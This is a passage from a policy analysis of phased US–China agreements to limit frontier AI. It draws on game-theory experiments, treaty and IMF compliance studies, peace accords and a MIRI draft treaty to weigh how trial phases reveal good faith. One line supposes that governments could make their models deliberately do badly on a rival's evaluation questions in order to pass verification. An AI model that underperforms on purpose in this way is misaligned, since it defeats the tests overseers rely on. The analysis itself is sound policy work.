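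Suppose an agreement runs for 12 months, and monitors raise a false alarm about an honest partner in 10% of months and a true alarm about a partner that cheats every month in 40%. The other government could end the agreement at the first alarm, suspend it for a month after each alarm, or suspend it after the first alarm and end it at the second.

| Response | Average months of cooperation with an honest partner | Average months of being cheated by a dishonest one |
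|---|---|---|
| End at the first alarm | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| Suspend for a month, then end at the second alarm | 10.2 | 4.9 |
| Suspend for a month after every alarm | 11.0 | 8.8 |

A government that ends the agreement at once loses the gains from cooperation if its partner is honest, but endless patience lets a dishonest partner keep cheating. With Kydd's payoffs, where a cooperative government gains 2 from each month of mutual compliance and loses 1 from each month of being cheated, the best choice depends on how much the government trusts its partner at the start. Ending the agreement at the first alarm is best if that trust is below about 0.29, and suspending it at every alarm is best if trust is above about 0.71. In between, the government should allow one alarm and leave at the second.

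The middle rule also does more to discourage cheating. An exploitative government gets 2 from each month it cheats a complying partner and 1 from each month both comply. If its partner only ever suspends for a month, the government gets 17.6 over the year by always cheating and 11.0 by complying. If its partner leaves at the second alarm, it gets 9.8 by always cheating and 10.2 by complying. But it could still get about 10.8 by cheating until the first alarm and complying afterwards, so the first suspension should probably last longer than a month.

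A good inquiry makes the alarms that remain afterward more reliable. Without one, an alarm in the first month would lower trust from 0.50 to 0.20. If the accused government's explanation resolved three quarters of false alarms but only a quarter of true ones, an alarm that remained unresolved after the inquiry would lower trust to about 0.08.

Patience should also depend on how much harm a breach could do. Suppose each month of being cheated did 10 units of harm instead of 1, because the other side was secretly training a model that could give it a decisive lead. Trust would then have to start at about 0.80 for it to make sense to tolerate even one alarm. A government can wait for an explanation of a late incident report, but if it finds signs of a secret training run, it may need to suspend its own limit before inspectors arrive.

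## How well early compliance predicts later cooperation

Even if both governments meet the conditions of the first phase, and every shortfall turns out to have an innocent explanation, each must still judge how likely the other is to keep the more demanding promises of the next phase. Experimenters have studied this question in games with rising stakes, and political scientists have studied it in the records of treaties and peace accords.

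States that comply early may cooperate later because the first phase led them to, for example by convincing each side that the other will comply. Or they may simply be the states that would have cooperated anyway, which is a selection effect. A selection effect is enough for forecasting later cooperation, but it gives no reason to think that pushing a reluctant state through the first phase will change what it does in the second.

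### Rising stakes when nobody gains by cheating

In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested gradually rising stakes on 256 people, mostly students, at Renmin University in Beijing. The players stayed in the same groups of four for 12 periods. In each period, every player received 20 points and chose whether to put a fixed number of them, the stake, into a common pool. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone held back, those who had contributed lost their stakes.

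The experimenters assigned players at random to different patterns of stakes, with 18 groups in each of the main ones.

| Pattern | Stake in periods 1 to 6 | Stake in periods 7 to 12 | Groups in which all four contributed in the final period |
|---|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 14 | 14 | 16.7% |
| Sudden jump | 2 | 14 | 33.3% |
| Gradual rise | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 14 | 61.1% |

Because the assignment was random, either the pattern of stakes or luck caused the differences. Luck is a very unlikely explanation for the gap between the gradual groups and those that started high. Luck is a little more plausible for the gap between the gradual groups and those with a sudden jump, since a difference that large in average success over the last six periods would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

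The most useful result for a phased agreement is that success in one period predicted success in the next much better when the stake rose slowly than when it jumped. When the stake rose slowly, a group that had just succeeded did so again more than 90% of the time. When it jumped from 2 to 14, fewer than half of the groups that had just succeeded at the low stake succeeded at the high one. Groups that failed had less than a 20% chance of success in the following period.

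This is weaker evidence for many small phases than it may seem, because the game's incentives favored cooperation. A player who is sure that the other three will contribute gains the stake by joining them and gains nothing by holding back. In the terms used here, every player is cooperative, at least as far as the points are concerned, and the only obstacle is the fear that someone else won't contribute. Contributing is worthwhile if the chance that all three others will contribute is at least one half, so each must be about 79% likely to contribute if they decide independently.

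Nobody in this game could profit by behaving well at first and cheating later. The players also didn't know how high the stakes would go or how many periods there would be, so they could hardly plan ahead. Two governments that had negotiated a phased agreement would know what the later phases involved.

The experiment therefore applies best to two cooperative governments that fear each other. They would have one advantage over the players, because an agreement between two parties is less fragile than one among four. If each party independently complies 90% of the time, two parties will both comply 81% of the time, but four will all comply only 66% of the time.

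After the 12 periods, the experimenters shuffled the players into new groups and kept the stake high. In the first period with their new partners, 86% of the players from the gradual groups contributed, compared with 74% of the others. The difference vanished by the next period. The players had apparently learned to trust particular partners, and that trust soon faded among strangers with a different history. Confidence between two national leaders may not outlast them either, although the break would be less complete because a new American president or Chinese leader would inherit officials, records and treaties.

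### Rising stakes when cheating pays

Early cooperation was a much worse guide to later cooperation in *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006). In this experiment, 110 students at the University of Wisconsin played 1,100 two-period games, and no two students played more than one game together. In each period, a player could either take *x* points or give the other player 3*x*. Each player earned 3*x* if both gave and *x* if both took. If only one took, that player earned 4*x* and the other earned nothing. Taking therefore earned a player *x* more than giving, whatever the other player did.

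The values of *x* for the two periods always added up to ten, and the experimenters varied the split. The table identifies each split by its first-phase stake. The last column is based on the most generous assumption, that everyone who cooperated late had also cooperated early.

| First-phase stake | Cooperated in the first period | Cooperated in the second period | Highest possible chance that an early cooperator also cooperated late |
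|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 78% | 8% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 14% | 18% |
| 0.43 | 67% | 13% | 19% |
| 0.67 | 55% | 16% | 29% |
| 1.00 | 42% | 14% | 33% |

When the first period was worth a ninth of the second, nearly four in five players cooperated early, and at least nine in ten of those later cheated. Kydd's model predicts this pattern when the first step puts too little at stake, and Yoder and Haynes likewise found that compliance at low stakes revealed little about a partner.

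In the 894 games with something at stake in both periods, players who had cooperated in the first period cooperated in the second 23% of the time, compared with 17% for those who had cheated. Both players cooperated in the first period in 232 games. Of these 232 games, both players cooperated again in 26 (11%) and both switched to cheating in 127.

The difference between 23% and 17% probably understates how well early cooperation predicted later cooperation. People cooperated early most often when the second period was worth most, which was also when they had most to gain by cheating in it. Comparing decisions made at the same stakes would be fairer and might show a larger difference. But the table shows so little late cooperation that early cooperation could not reliably predict it under any comparison.

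Starting small still raised the players' earnings. Pairs earned most when the first period's stake was between half and two thirds of the second's. At a ratio of 0.67, the two players together earned an average of 32.7 points out of a possible 60, compared with 20 if neither had ever cooperated.

Each decision to give instead of take added 2*x* points to the pair's total. At the rates in the table, about 8.8 of the 12.7 extra points came from the first period, although it held only 40% of the stakes. For an AI agreement, this suggests choosing a first phase that would be worthwhile even if the second never happened.

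Players did not cooperate more as they gained experience, either. Over all 20 rounds, they cooperated 44% of the time in the first period and 20% in the second. In the last ten rounds, the rates were 35% and 11%.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for most agreements between governments. The players knew that the second period was the last, so a cheat had no future cooperation to lose. A government that cheats in the main phase of an open-ended agreement normally loses the agreement's later benefits. However, a government that expected a secret training run to give it a decisive lead might see the run as the last period, because it would no longer need its partner afterwards.

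### The point at which a cheat stops pretending

In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), the economist Joel Watson modelled a relationship without a fixed end between two partners who are unsure of each other, jointly set the stakes and may betray each other at any time. They start small and raise the stakes as they learn about each other. In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), he showed for the same kind of relationship that two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first, and that in the most efficient arrangements good and bad partners quickly become distinguishable. This happens more slowly in the 1999 model, where the plan must also be one the partners won't be tempted to renegotiate. Governments can renegotiate too, so the slower model may be more realistic.

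Watson's result resembles Kydd's, but it depends on the stakes rising along a suitable path. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) shows what such a path can look like in a game between a "sender", who chooses how much to trust, and a "receiver", who either returns that trust or defaults. The points in the basic version were as follows.

| Trust offered | Sender, if the receiver returns it | Sender, if the receiver defaults | Receiver, by returning it | Receiver, by defaulting |
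|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32 | 20 | 22 | 42 |
| Medium | 44 | 12 | 36 | 72 |
| High | 56 | 0 | 42 | 80 |

If the sender doesn't trust the receiver, the sender gets 24 and the receiver gets 15. The game continues for an unknown number of rounds. A receiver values each round half as much as the one before it. If a receiver defaults, the sender never trusts that receiver again.

An untrustworthy receiver has to decide when to default. Defaulting on low trust is worth 42 now and the equivalent of 15 from all later rounds, or 57 in total. Returning low trust and defaulting on medium trust in the next round is worth 22 + 36 + 7.5, or 65.5, so behaving well at first can be the better choice. At medium trust, however, defaulting at once is worth 87, while waiting one more round to default on high trust is worth 83.5.

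An untrustworthy receiver may return a low offer but will always default on a medium one. In theory, the sender sometimes repeats the low offer to make waiting for a larger one less attractive. In one equilibrium of the basic version, untrustworthy receivers then return the first low offer only three times in eleven. If the sender initially puts the probability that the receiver is trustworthy at 0.125, one returned low offer raises it to 0.34, and a returned medium offer raises it to 1.

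The medium step separates the two kinds because cheating there brings 90% of the gain available at high trust. The gain from cheating is 42 at low trust, 72 at medium and 80 at high. A sender whose partner defaults at medium trust loses 12 points, half the loss at high trust. This combination is ideal for a test because it gives a cheat little reason to wait and limits the other side's loss.

It would be hard to build such a step into an AI agreement, because a cheat often gains at its victim's expense. A government that secretly trained a stronger model during a partial pause would gain a military advantage over its rival. Negotiators might do better with commercial benefits. For example, they could open most of the promised trade in the middle phase, so that a government planning to take the benefits and leave would have little reason to wait for the last phase. But that would expose only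 a cheat that wanted the trade, not one that was waiting for a military lead.

Kartal and colleagues also ran the game with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz, with and without gradual steps. Without them, senders could offer only high trust or none. In the basic game, pairs achieved 33% of the possible joint gain with gradual steps and 46% without. Gradual steps helped only in the version where trusting was riskiest, which included computer players that always defaulted. Pairs in that version achieved 13% with gradual steps and 1% without. In two versions of intermediate risk, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

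Many senders were willing to risk high trust in the safer versions, so starting low mainly delayed the benefits. Receivers also tended to be more trustworthy when the choice was all or nothing. *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues, 2008) likewise reports mixed results from comparing small, growing investments with other arrangements.

Washington and Beijing are probably closer to the riskiest version, at least on limits to frontier AI, so there is still a case for starting small. The case is weaker for subjects on which they already trust each other, such as preventing terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen, because a long series of trial phases there might only postpone useful work.

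### Treaties that ask for little

States keep most of the treaties they sign, but this may not mean that early compliance predicts later cooperation. In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, interpreted the record optimistically. They argued that most breaches result from ambiguous texts, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and that governments should respond by solving problems together rather than punishing each other.

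In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high but think it has a different cause. They compare treaties to the pieces a school orchestra chooses to play. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. Similarly, governments tend to sign treaties they expect to keep, so high compliance may only mean that the treaties required little.

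They measure what a treaty asks for by its "depth", meaning how far it moves governments from the course they would otherwise have taken. Some well-known agreements turn out to be shallow by this standard:

- The American–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was not building any, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started.
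- The SALT II agreement of 1979 required cuts in launchers and bombers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The limits fitted what both sides already planned.
- Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments promised to cut chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but most of the cuts came before they ratified it.

The overall record can be misleading. Suppose that 90 of 100 treaties are shallow and 10 are deep, and that states keep 98% of the shallow ones and half of the deep ones. The overall compliance rate is then about 93%, which is much too high an estimate for the next deep treaty.

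Downs and colleagues also explain why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their model of two countries that each charge a 100% tariff, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperation as the agreed tariff cut gets larger. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Two governments could therefore keep to a small cut for years under a weak threat without learning whether the same threat would sustain a large one.

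The history of oil pollution at sea gives this view some support. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge, and tankers exceeded the limit by three to thirty times. New rules then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. These tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo, yet compliance was almost perfect. Inspectors could see whether a ship had them, and ports could turn away or detain a ship without them, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. For the same reason, rules about equipment for AI data centres might be easier to enforce than rules about what people do with it.

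One objection to the argument is that nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so any estimate of a treaty's depth is partly guesswork. Another is that the treaties that eliminated medium-range missiles and cut long-range ones look deep but contained no penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was changing so fast that its earlier plans are a poor baseline. This may be right, but the same reply could explain away almost any deep agreement between reforming governments. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

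Their evidence, a set of prominent cases, shows how selection can produce a good compliance record without any change in behaviour, but it does not measure how much compliance is due to shallow treaties. The warning about selection applies directly to AI. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. A limit at that level would have required no change to those models, so perfect compliance would mainly have shown that the limit was generous.

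Governments could estimate depth before the first phase begins. Washington's analysts, for example, might forecast how many training runs above a certain size Chinese companies would carry out without an agreement. If they expected 12 and the agreement allowed 15, compliance would be almost no evidence of good faith. If it allowed six, compliance would mean giving up six of the expected runs. Writing the forecast down would also stop officials from deciding later that the promise had been difficult to keep.

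### Do treaties change states or select them?

The political scientists Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein tried to separate the two effects statistically, using a promise that governments make to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Under Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement, a government promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions or use discriminatory exchange rates without the Fund's approval. Members could delay making this promise and keep their existing restrictions, and many did for decades. Researchers could compare governments that had made the promise with those that had not.

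Simmons published her study in the *American Political Science Review* in 2000, using yearly records of payment restrictions from the late 1960s to the 1990s. She found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments. The effect was especially strong for governments that had recently removed restrictions and wanted to rebuild a reputation for openness. Governments were also more likely to accept Article VIII and comply with it if others in their region did. She thought they feared losing business to their neighbours more than they feared the IMF.

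Von Stein replied to Simmons in the same journal in 2005 that the Article VIII promise might screen governments instead of constraining them. The IMF preferred countries to remove their restrictions before accepting Article VIII, so those that signed had usually shown they could do without them. Simmons had controlled for recorded differences between countries, such as economic conditions, but could not directly control for unrecorded ones, such as how strongly a government believed in open markets.

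Suppose, for illustration, that 50 governments believe in open payments and 50 do not, and that 90% of the believers and 30% of the others keep payments open whether or not they sign. If only the believers sign, the share keeping payments open will be 60 percentage points higher among signatories than among the rest, even though signing had no effect.

Von Stein used a statistical model that estimated the decision to sign and the later behaviour together, which allowed for unrecorded causes that affected both. Once she accounted for these causes, signing itself seemed to have little effect. She concluded that most of the difference in behaviour came from the conditions that had led governments to sign.

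Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same issue. They accepted that selection was a problem but objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about how the unrecorded causes were distributed. They used matching instead, comparing governments that had signed with governments that had not but were similar in their recorded characteristics. Signing still appeared to reduce restrictions. They also pointed out that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them, so evidence of screening does not disprove an effect on behaviour.

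Both sides agreed that governments that had signed behaved differently from those that had not, but they disagreed about why. Neither method settles that question, because matching cannot remove a difference that nobody recorded, and von Stein's model can mislead if its assumptions about such differences are wrong.

A government testing another's good faith wants the first phase to screen, that is, to show whether the other government already intends to cooperate. Von Stein's result is therefore a problem only for a negotiator who hopes that the first phase will make a hostile government more cooperative.

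Screening also stops working if outsiders make the first step too attractive. In the invented example, suppose the IMF offered every government a large loan for signing and all 100 accepted. Only 60% of signatories would then keep payments open, the same rate as among all governments before the offer. Similarly, if Washington offered advanced chips to any government that joined the first phase of an AI agreement, more governments would join, but joining would be weaker evidence of good faith.

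These IMF studies apply only loosely to agreements between two nuclear powers. Simmons and von Stein could compare many governments over many years, but there is only one relationship between the United States and China. Traders also quickly notice when a government blocks payments, and they can take their business elsewhere. A government that hid a training run would face no such reaction until someone discovered it.

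### What happens after civil wars

Civil wars offer a closer parallel in one respect, because former enemies have to make dangerous concessions to each other in stages. Matthew Hoddie and Caroline Hartzell's 2003 study covered fewer than twenty settlements that required the two sides to share military power, for example by bringing rebels into the national army. Peace was more likely to last where the parties had fully carried out these provisions. They interpreted full implementation as a costly signal, since leaders who merge their forces with the enemy's give up some of their ability to fight and may anger their own followers.

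The Peace Accords Matrix, a database at Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, covers 34 comprehensive accords signed between 1989 and 2012 and 51 types of provision, from ceasefires to land reform. For each of up to ten years after signing, researchers score how fully the parties have carried out each provision. Madhav Joshi and Jason Quinn used these scores in a 2017 study and found that peace lasted longer where the parties had implemented more of their accord, even peace with armed groups that had not signed it.

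Both studies show that implementation is correlated with lasting peace, but neither could assign implementation at random, so the reasons are less clear. Renewed fighting stops implementation, which would produce the same correlation even if implementation did nothing to prevent fighting. Yearly scores help with this problem because researchers can compare implementation in one year with fighting in a later one. It is harder to rule out causes that affect both implementation and peace, such as exhaustion after a long war or a large force of peacekeepers.

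The small number of accords also limits what anyone can learn from them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the parties implemented 17 accords well and 17 badly, and war resumed after three of the first group (18%) and eight of the second (47%). Even if implementation made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 14% of the time. Counting each year of each accord separately produces many more observations, but years of peace in the same country are not independent of each other.

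Another 2017 study, by Joshi, Quinn and Erik Melander, found that the first election after an accord was less likely to lead back to war if the parties had already carried out measures to accommodate the former rebels, such as amnesties or power-sharing. An election can leave the loser with nothing, so a party that already has some protection has less to fear from it. This too is only a correlation, but it suggests that the choice of early steps can matter more than their number. In an AI agreement, governments might similarly need protection for their most sensitive sites before they accept a limit that could leave them behind.

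Early success with one kind of provision can be a poor guide to another. The Kroc Institute has tracked Colombia's 2016 peace accord. FARC handed over its weapons within a year, but after five years the parties had completed only about 30% of their commitments and had not started about 15%. Rural reform was especially slow. It needed money, legislation and the cooperation of local landowners, and disarmament had not tested whether the parties could secure any of these.

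Disarmament may also bring peace without revealing anyone's intentions. A guerrilla army that has handed over its rifles is less able to return to war, even if its leaders want to. Most of the first steps proposed for AI lack this advantage, because a government that has reported incidents, declared its chips or shared test results can still train any model it likes. If inspectors sealed some of those chips in storage, the government would have fewer to cheat with, as long as the seals held and it had no hidden replacements.

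## Drawing up a full sequence: a worked example

To turn these steps into an agreement, negotiators would have to order and date them and decide how much evidence of good faith each must provide. The most detailed published sequence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) until it can be made safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a full draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with a six-stage path in an appendix. They call the path hypothetical and do not recommend it.

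### MIRI's stages

| Stage | What the American and Chinese governments do | Could an exploitative government go along with it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and make limited declarations about chips | Yes, at almost no cost |
| 2 | Open secure channels, describe their most consequential AI systems and their data centres to each other once a year, and give notice of large training runs | Yes, by leaving out whatever it wants to hide |
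| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways to verify how chips are used | Probably, if it chooses the test sites |
| 4 | Put the agreement into force, with capped training, registered chips, inspections and restricted research | Only at a high price |

In the last two stages, the world works on making superintelligence safe and then builds it. The United States and China have already done parts of the first two stages. Their understanding on human involvement in military decisions resembles the declaration in stage one, and their incident channel belongs to stage two.

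Verified limits begin only in stage four. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ in writing. Governments would also have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen of these chips could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

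Inspectors would start with the largest sites, monitoring clusters above 10,000 chips from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest would take up to two years. But as in Minsk, two parts of the agreement set different timetables. The draft's main text gives governments 120 days to register every cluster, so a government that followed the appendix could be in breach for about 20 months. The drafters could easily fix this.

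An exploitative government could probably complete the first two stages without giving up anything it needed. The yearly description of data centres comes closest to testing good faith, because a rival could check it against satellite images, though not by sending inspectors. The tests in stage three would reveal more if each side chose which of the other's sites to use for them. Otherwise, the first strong evidence of intentions would come in stage four, after the limits had begun.

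Scher and colleagues did not design the early stages to test good faith. They expect governments to move from one stage to the next as political will grows, and they rely on verification in stage four because they assume the parties will distrust each other. The early stages would still build habits and give engineers time to develop tools. But the appendix sets no dates or conditions for moving between stages, so a government that wanted talks without limits could stay in stage two for years.

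### A schedule with three trial phases

The schedule below moves up the steps that reveal whether each government is acting in good faith. Its dates and figures are invented. If both governments pass all three phases, a limit of 10²⁵ operations on any single training run takes effect in month 19.

| | Phase 1: months 1–6 | Phase 2: months 7–12 | Phase 3: months 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Report defined AI incidents within 15 days, and send a statement every month | Declare all sites with more than 1,000 advanced chips | Let the other side rerun agreed tests on one closed model |
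| Check | Incidents that the other side discovers independently | Chip counts, plus a visit to one undeclared building of the other side's choice | Comparison of the two sets of scores |
| Condition for moving on | Six statements, and no unexplained omission | No refused visit, and counts within 2% of the declaration | No gap in scores that the experts cannot explain |
| Response to a serious breach | Inquiry, and a delay to phase 2 | Hold back the next part of the site list, but continue inspections | Withdraw access to the model, but continue phases 1 and 2 |

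A joint technical team would establish the facts. Each phase would start on its scheduled date unless the team had reported an unresolved breach. Duties from earlier phases would continue, so by the end Washington and Beijing would each have 18 months of the other's incident reports.

Each government gives the other's testers access to its models last, because this is the riskiest disclosure. If one catches the other hiding a data centre in month 10, it will not yet have given that access.

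### What a pass would prove

Suppose each government begins with a trust of 0.30 in the other. The pass rates in this table are also invented.

| Phase | Cooperative governments that pass | Exploitative governments that pass | Trust after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 95% | 85% | 0.32 |
| Inspected compute declarations | 90% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Rerun evaluations with model access | 90% | 40% | 0.66 |

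The arithmetic is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary governments, 300 cooperative and 700 exploitative. In phase 1, 285 of the cooperative governments and 595 of the exploitative ones pass, so 32% of the remaining 880 are cooperative. After phase 2, about 257 cooperative and 298 exploitative governments remain, so the cooperative share is 46%. After phase 3, about 231 and 119 remain, and the share is 66%.

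Incident reporting takes a third of the time and adds only 0.02 to trust. It may still prevent a war, but it is unlikely to persuade a sceptical legislature.

Whether trust of 0.66 is enough depends on the payoffs in the main phase. With Kydd's payoffs, a cooperative government needs trust of 0.5 to sign. If the loss from being cheated is three times the gain from mutual restraint, the government needs 0.75 and would still refuse. If inspectors detected cheating early enough to halve that loss, the threshold would fall to 0.60 and the government would sign.

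About 69 of the 300 cooperative governments would also fail a phase. If failures are independent, the chance that two cooperative governments both finish is only 59%. Giving everyone a second attempt at each phase would raise that to about 96%, assuming the same pass rates. But the share of exploitative governments that finish would also rise, from 17% to 47%. If a pass at the second attempt counted as much as one at the first, finishing would raise trust only to 0.47. The team should therefore allow a repeat only when it has found an innocent cause for the failure.

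The result is also sensitive to single guesses. If exploitative governments learned to make their models do badly on the rival's questions, and 80% of them passed phase 3 instead of 40%, finishing would raise trust to 0.49.

### Why the phases are not independent

Multiplying the pass rates assumes that an exploitative government that has passed two phases is no more likely to pass the third than any other exploitative government. This is almost certainly wrong, because governments differ in patience and in how well they hide things.

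Suppose 280 of the 700 exploitative governments are patient and skilful enough to pass every phase. Of the other 420, three quarters can pass phase 1, one sixth can pass phase 2 and none can pass phase 3. Taken separately, the phases still have pass rates of 85%, 50% and 40%. But now 280 exploitative governments finish the sequence instead of 119, and trust ends at 0.45 instead of 0.66. Phase 3 raises trust by less than 0.02, because nearly all the governments it could catch have already failed an earlier phase.

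Honest failures probably overlap too. A cooperative government that refuses inspectors because it fears for its secrets is likely to refuse foreign testers for the same reason. If these failures overlapped as much as possible, 270 cooperative governments would finish the sequence, and trust would end at 0.49, still below one half.

More phases of the same kind would do little about this. It would be better to add something that puts a patient cheat at a particular disadvantage. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes one candidate. Each country would build new data centres where its rival could disable them if the deal collapsed, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A government that planned to break the agreement would lose the computers it most wanted to use. An honest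 government might also refuse the arrangement, since its rival could disable the computers on a pretext.

### The cost of eighteen months

While the governments test each other, developers learn to do more with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, or about 15 times in 18 months. By month 19, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would therefore allow a model that would have needed about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations when the agreement was signed. The same paper finds that the best models improve each year by about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that pace, they would improve by about one and a half times that difference before any limit applied.

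Estimates of the efficiency gain differ widely, and the choice matters more the longer the trial lasts.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over 9 months | Gain over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | 2.1 times | 4.4 times |
| 6 times | 3.8 times | 15 times |
| 60 times | 22 times | 465 times |

The lowest figure corresponds to the necessary compute halving every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites this estimate, which is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The highest figure is the upper end of MIRI's range.

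*Efficiency vs Capability* also cites a finding that all but about 2.6-fold of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If that pattern holds, better algorithms help large data centres far more than small hidden ones, but they would still weaken a fixed limit on large runs.

AI development may also be speeding up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an independent group found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

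An exploitative government therefore has a reason to comply slowly. It can dispute a definition, ask for another month to collect chip records or propose an extra round of technical talks. Each looks reasonable, and its developers can train whatever they like during the delay. At a sixfold yearly gain, three months of delay also makes the eventual limit about 1.6 times as generous.

### Shorter phases

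Cutting each phase from six months to three would bring the limit into force after nine months, when algorithms would be about four times as efficient rather than 15 times. It would also leave less time for an election or a trade dispute to interrupt the sequence.

Shortening the phases weakens some tests more than others. Inspectors can count the chips at a site in days, but a test of incident reporting has to wait for incidents. Suppose a country has five reportable incidents a year, hides them all, and its rival discovers 30% of them. The rival would have about a 53% chance of discovering at least one in six months, but only 31% in three. A shorter phase is also easier to fake, since an exploitative government has to behave for only half as long.

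### Running phases at once

If all three phases started on the same day, the governments could finish in six months, when algorithms would be about 2.4 times as efficient. Trust would still reach 0.66 in the simple calculation, because the order of the evidence doesn't affect the total.

The order matters for safety, however. In the staged version, about 400 of the 700 exploitative governments fail before they get access to a rival's model. In the simultaneous version, all 700 get that access at the start. Officials would also have to set up three unfamiliar procedures at once, so they would make more honest mistakes.

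Phases 1 and 2 could overlap with much less danger. Incident reports reveal little that an enemy could use to train a better model, and lists of large data centres mostly describe buildings that satellites can see. Model access could follow in months 7 to 12, and the limit in month 13.

### Limits that adjust

Governments could also keep the longer schedule and have the limit tighten automatically. The limit would have to fall by about 36% every three months to offset a sixfold yearly gain.

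Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the American and Chinese governments both approved it. Either government could therefore restore the looser threshold by withholding approval. An automatic reduction would instead take effect by default, putting the burden on whoever wanted to stop it. If the reductions ran from the date of signing, an exploitative government could not get a looser limit by delaying, though it could still train freely during the delay.

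But a limit of 10²⁵ operations that fell sixfold a year would fall to about 7 × 10²³ after 18 months. By the MIRI draft's figures, a site with 1,000 H100s, too small for satellites to find reliably, could exceed that in about eight days. The governments would also have to agree on the rate, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard that would be to measure. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI, had unusual access to the company. Even so, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it might help other developers, and a Chinese agency could hardly expect to see more.

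Another option is to limit what training achieves instead of how much compute it uses. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal of this kind from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on limits based partly on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

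A limit on loss would not weaken as the first stage became more efficient. But Kaplan notes that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. A foreign government would also need access to the half-trained model to check the loss.

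Detection deadlines also have to shorten. In Gan's example, the time available to detect a secret programme falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 8.6 months a year later. Inspectors who then took ten months to find one would meet a one-year standard but still be too late.

### Going straight to verified limits

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the two governments skip the trial and agree on verified limits without first establishing good faith. Kokotajlo and his colleagues offer this scenario, which they call "Plan A", as a recommendation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace.

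The case for skipping the trial is strong if verification works. Inspectors who know where almost all the chips are can protect a government against a rival it does not trust, so eighteen months spent testing the rival's good faith may be wasted. The planners expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and they calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A trial also gives an agreement more time to collapse before it has achieved anything.

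That calculation now looks less secure. Plan A would let developers publish advances in algorithms, assuming that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. But Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which, as backslashN points out, suggests that unmonitored clusters could become dangerous much sooner. The MIRI draft tries to avoid the problem by restricting research on algorithms too. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. However, conversations between researchers are much harder to monitor than data centres.

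Verification also leaves the main bargain unsettled. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, asks who would keep the technological lead, who would set the thresholds and who would inspect sites linked to the military. Washington may reject a deal that lets China catch up, and Beijing may view a deal as containment if it preserves the American lead. Good conduct in a trial would not settle these questions either, though it might make each side less afraid of the other's gains.

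The governments also could not impose limits immediately. Astral Codex Ten puts the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away, and registering small clusters under MIRI's proposal takes up to two years. This considerably weakens the objection that a trial would delay the limits. If engineers started building the monitoring equipment on the day of signing, a 12-month trial could run while they worked and might add very little delay.

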